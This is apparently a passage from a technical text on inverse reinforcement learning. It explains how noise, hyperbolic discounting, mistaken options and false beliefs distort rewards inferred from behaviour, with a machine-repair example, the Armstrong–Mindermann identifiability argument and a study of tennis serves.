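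How much a small error matters depends on which choice it affects. Suppose that on one day in fifty the operator presses one of two buttons, "run" or "repair", at random. The operator then repairs a worn machine on 69.8 percent of days instead of 70.2, and a good machine on 1 percent instead of 0.03. An observer who doesn't know about the slips still estimates the cost of repairing a worn machine at about 3.0. But the observer infers a reward of +0.5 for repairing a good machine instead of −3, which wrongly implies that the operator likes doing it.

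Inferring Q-values under the softmax rule involves taking a logarithm, which magnifies errors in small probabilities. When an action has probability $p$, a small change in $p$ changes the inferred difference in Q-values, in units of λ, by $1/(p(1-p))$ times as much. This factor is about 5 for repairing a worn machine and about 3,200 for repairing a good one. The rewards inferred for the rarest actions are therefore the least reliable, even with unlimited data.

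In 2022, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also proved that the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model if the log-probability of the behaviour curves downwards strongly enough as the reward parameters change. In the machine example, this curvature with respect to the difference in Q-values is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 for a worn machine but only 0.0003 for a good one. Their experiments in discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data, supported the theory. Better human models should therefore lead to more accurate inferred rewards, at least where the data contain a reasonable mix of choices.

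When the demonstrator is nearly indifferent, even a small departure from the assumed choice model can reverse the inferred preference. If two actions are worth 0 and 0.02 at λ = 1, the model predicts that the demonstrator takes the better one 50.5 percent of the time. A habit that shifts one choice in a hundred from the better action to the worse one is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The absolute error in the reward is tiny, but a distance that ignores reward scale would count it as a complete reversal.

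### Biases that an observer can model

People also depart from the standard models in systematic ways. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, so a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a reward $t$ days away is worth $1/(1+0.2t)$ of its full amount. Someone who discounts this way prefers 10 today to 11 tomorrow, since 11 tomorrow is worth only 9.2 today. The same person prefers 11 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days. No fixed discount factor allows both choices, so an observer who assumes a fixed factor has to explain the reversal with a special liking for rewards received today.

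Other experiments test softmax by changing the options. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that a larger share of people chose a product when the options also included one that was clearly inferior to it but not to its rival. This can't happen under softmax, the Shannon or Tsallis regularisers, or any random utility model, because in all of them a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. Some later studies failed to reproduce the effect when people saw pictures or real products instead of numerical descriptions, so its importance outside the laboratory is uncertain.

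An observer can also be wrong about what the options were. If a commuter takes the bus because their car is being repaired, an observer who thinks the car was available will infer a preference for buses. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in 2020 and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that the consequences are catastrophic in some cases.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the effects of many biases in simulation. They represented each bias, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, as a change to the Bellman equation and inferred rewards from the resulting behaviour. Treating a systematically biased demonstrator as merely noisy gave much worse results than modelling the bias, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess about the reward. But when the observer modelled the bias correctly, a biased demonstrator could be more informative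 than a perfectly rational one.

The machine example illustrates both effects. Suppose the observer thinks that a repair costs 1, 2, 3 or 6, each with probability ¼, and the true cost is 3. An operator who maximises exactly with a discount factor of ½ repairs a worn machine whenever the cost is below about 4.7. Seeing repairs, the observer can rule out only 6, so the probability of the true cost rises to ⅓. A short-sighted operator with a discount factor of 0.3 repairs only if the cost is below about 2.5, so this operator never repairs the machine. An observer who knows the operator's discount factor can then rule out 1 and 2, which raises the probability of the true cost to ½, but one who assumes a discount factor of ½ concludes that a repair must cost 6 and gives the true cost a probability of zero.

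Short-sightedness helps here because it puts the operator close to changing the decision, where behaviour depends on the cost, but biases don't help in general. The observer also has to know the bias, which raises the question of where that knowledge could come from.

### Can behaviour alone separate reward from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot learn a person's bias and reward together from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

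Several combinations of planner and reward always fit the same behaviour. For example, an operator might always run a good machine and always repair a worn one. This operator could be fully rational and get a reward for each action that follows this schedule. The operator could also be fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and get a penalty for each such action. Or the operator might have no preferences and a planner that produces the schedule whatever the reward is. All three explanations fit every past and future observation, but they differ on whether the operator would welcome a change in the schedule.

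A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. If the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, no explanation can be much simpler than the policy, because every explanation has to reproduce the policy. Each of the three explanations above consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably more complex, because it describes the person's values and biases separately. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds only a few lines to any explanation, so comparing complexity hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

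The argument holds only up to those few lines of code, so it does not prove that the true explanation is always more complex than the degenerate ones. It also applies to one pair at a time, for a complete policy, with no outside information. Still, it shows that an observer can't rely on simplicity to find the right explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as evidence of a preference, such as the assumption that people who express regret about a choice have made a mistake. Expressions of regret are themselves behaviour, so they help only if the observer already knows how to interpret them. Regularised inverse reinforcement learning makes a much stronger assumption by fixing the planner in advance. Choosing Ω and λ rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations, leaving only the ambiguity in the reward.

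Another approach is to observe people in tasks where the reward is known. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated demonstrators that had biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. They first trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards to learn how the demonstrators plan. They then held this network fixed and searched for the reward that best explained behaviour in new tasks. They also tried a version without known rewards, which began by assuming that the demonstrators were close to optimal.

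Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain. The method also requires people to have the same biases in both kinds of task, but someone who plans carefully in a game with a clear score may be careless at work.

A more modest approach is to choose a family of models with a few unknown parameters. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 method by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak for studying people who gather information at a cost before choosing. The method tests whether the choices fit this model and, if they do, estimates both the reward and the information cost. The estimates still depend on the assumption that costly information explains the errors, but the test can at least reject that assumption.

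### False beliefs on the tennis court

A demonstrator with a sensible goal and good planning can still act badly because of a false belief. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) look for such beliefs in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, the study mentioned earlier, which treats winning the service game as the server's only reward. Their main analysis covers ten pairings of elite men on hard courts, with about 1,000 to 2,400 serves each. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the receiver's right or at the body.

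A server who always picked the same direction would be predictable, so game theory predicts a random mixture. In equilibrium, every direction must give the same probability of winning the game, or the server would choose the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues estimated the chance that each serve lands in and the chance of winning the rally that follows. They allowed both to depend on the score and on the direction of recent serves. One of their tests rejected equal chances of winning for seven of the ten pairings.

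They then calculated the best serve in every situation, assuming the receiver's behaviour stays the same. The table compares the percentage of service games the server won with the percentage predicted for these best serves. The last column comes from a structural model in which the server chooses optimally, apart from small random errors, but may have false beliefs about how likely each serve is to succeed.

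| Server and receiver | Games won | Predicted with best serves | Implied by the estimated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71.2 | 91.6 | 65.0 |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 82.9 | 93.7 | 79.7 |
| Federer to Djokovic | 81.0 | 87.7 | 75.9 |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72.1 | 86.9 | 58.4 |

The estimated temperatures were small, so random errors explained little of the behaviour. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers optimise quite well but have false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. If so, better statistics should improve a player's serving. They see the growth of tennis analytics as a sign that players lack such information.

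The evidence for false beliefs is less direct than the evidence for missed opportunities. At a low temperature, the structural model mixes directions only if they look almost equally good to the server, so the estimation adjusts the server's beliefs until the directions do. In the version shown in the table, where the server plans for the whole game, the estimated beliefs are implausibly pessimistic. Murray would have to expect to win 58 percent of his service games against Djokovic, when he actually won 72 percent. The tests reject this version for most pairings.

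Models with shorter planning horizons fit better. The model in which the server thinks only about the current point fit best for four pairings, and the one in which the server thinks only about the current serve fit best for three. Planning for the whole game fit best for one, and for the other two a purely statistical description fit better than all three models. So even when the reward is known, the data don't clearly show how far ahead the players plan, and the estimated beliefs depend on which planning horizon is assumed.

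The reward may also be less certain than it looks. A server might accept a slightly lower chance of winning a game to avoid long rallies and save energy for the rest of the match. The model doesn't include this preference, so it would appear as a false belief about which serves succeed. The opposite error occurs with the operator who wrongly trusts every repair, whose false belief looks like a low repair cost.

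Other researchers doubt that the players make large mistakes. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction, and women's were somewhat further from it. Anderson and colleagues reply that earlier studies looked at single points, where the gains are small and hard to detect. The scoring system magnifies these gains, so raising the chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning the game from 50 to 62 percent.

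Part of the predicted gain would also disappear because receivers would notice the new pattern and adapt. Anderson and colleagues therefore advise players against adopting the calculated serves as they stand, and say that only field experiments could confirm the gains.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set the payoffs and know what evidence each person has seen. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Mu and co-authors attribute suboptimal choices in such experiments to beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. An observer who assumed that the subjects held correct beliefs and chose with random error would misread what they wanted, even though the researchers had set the rewards.
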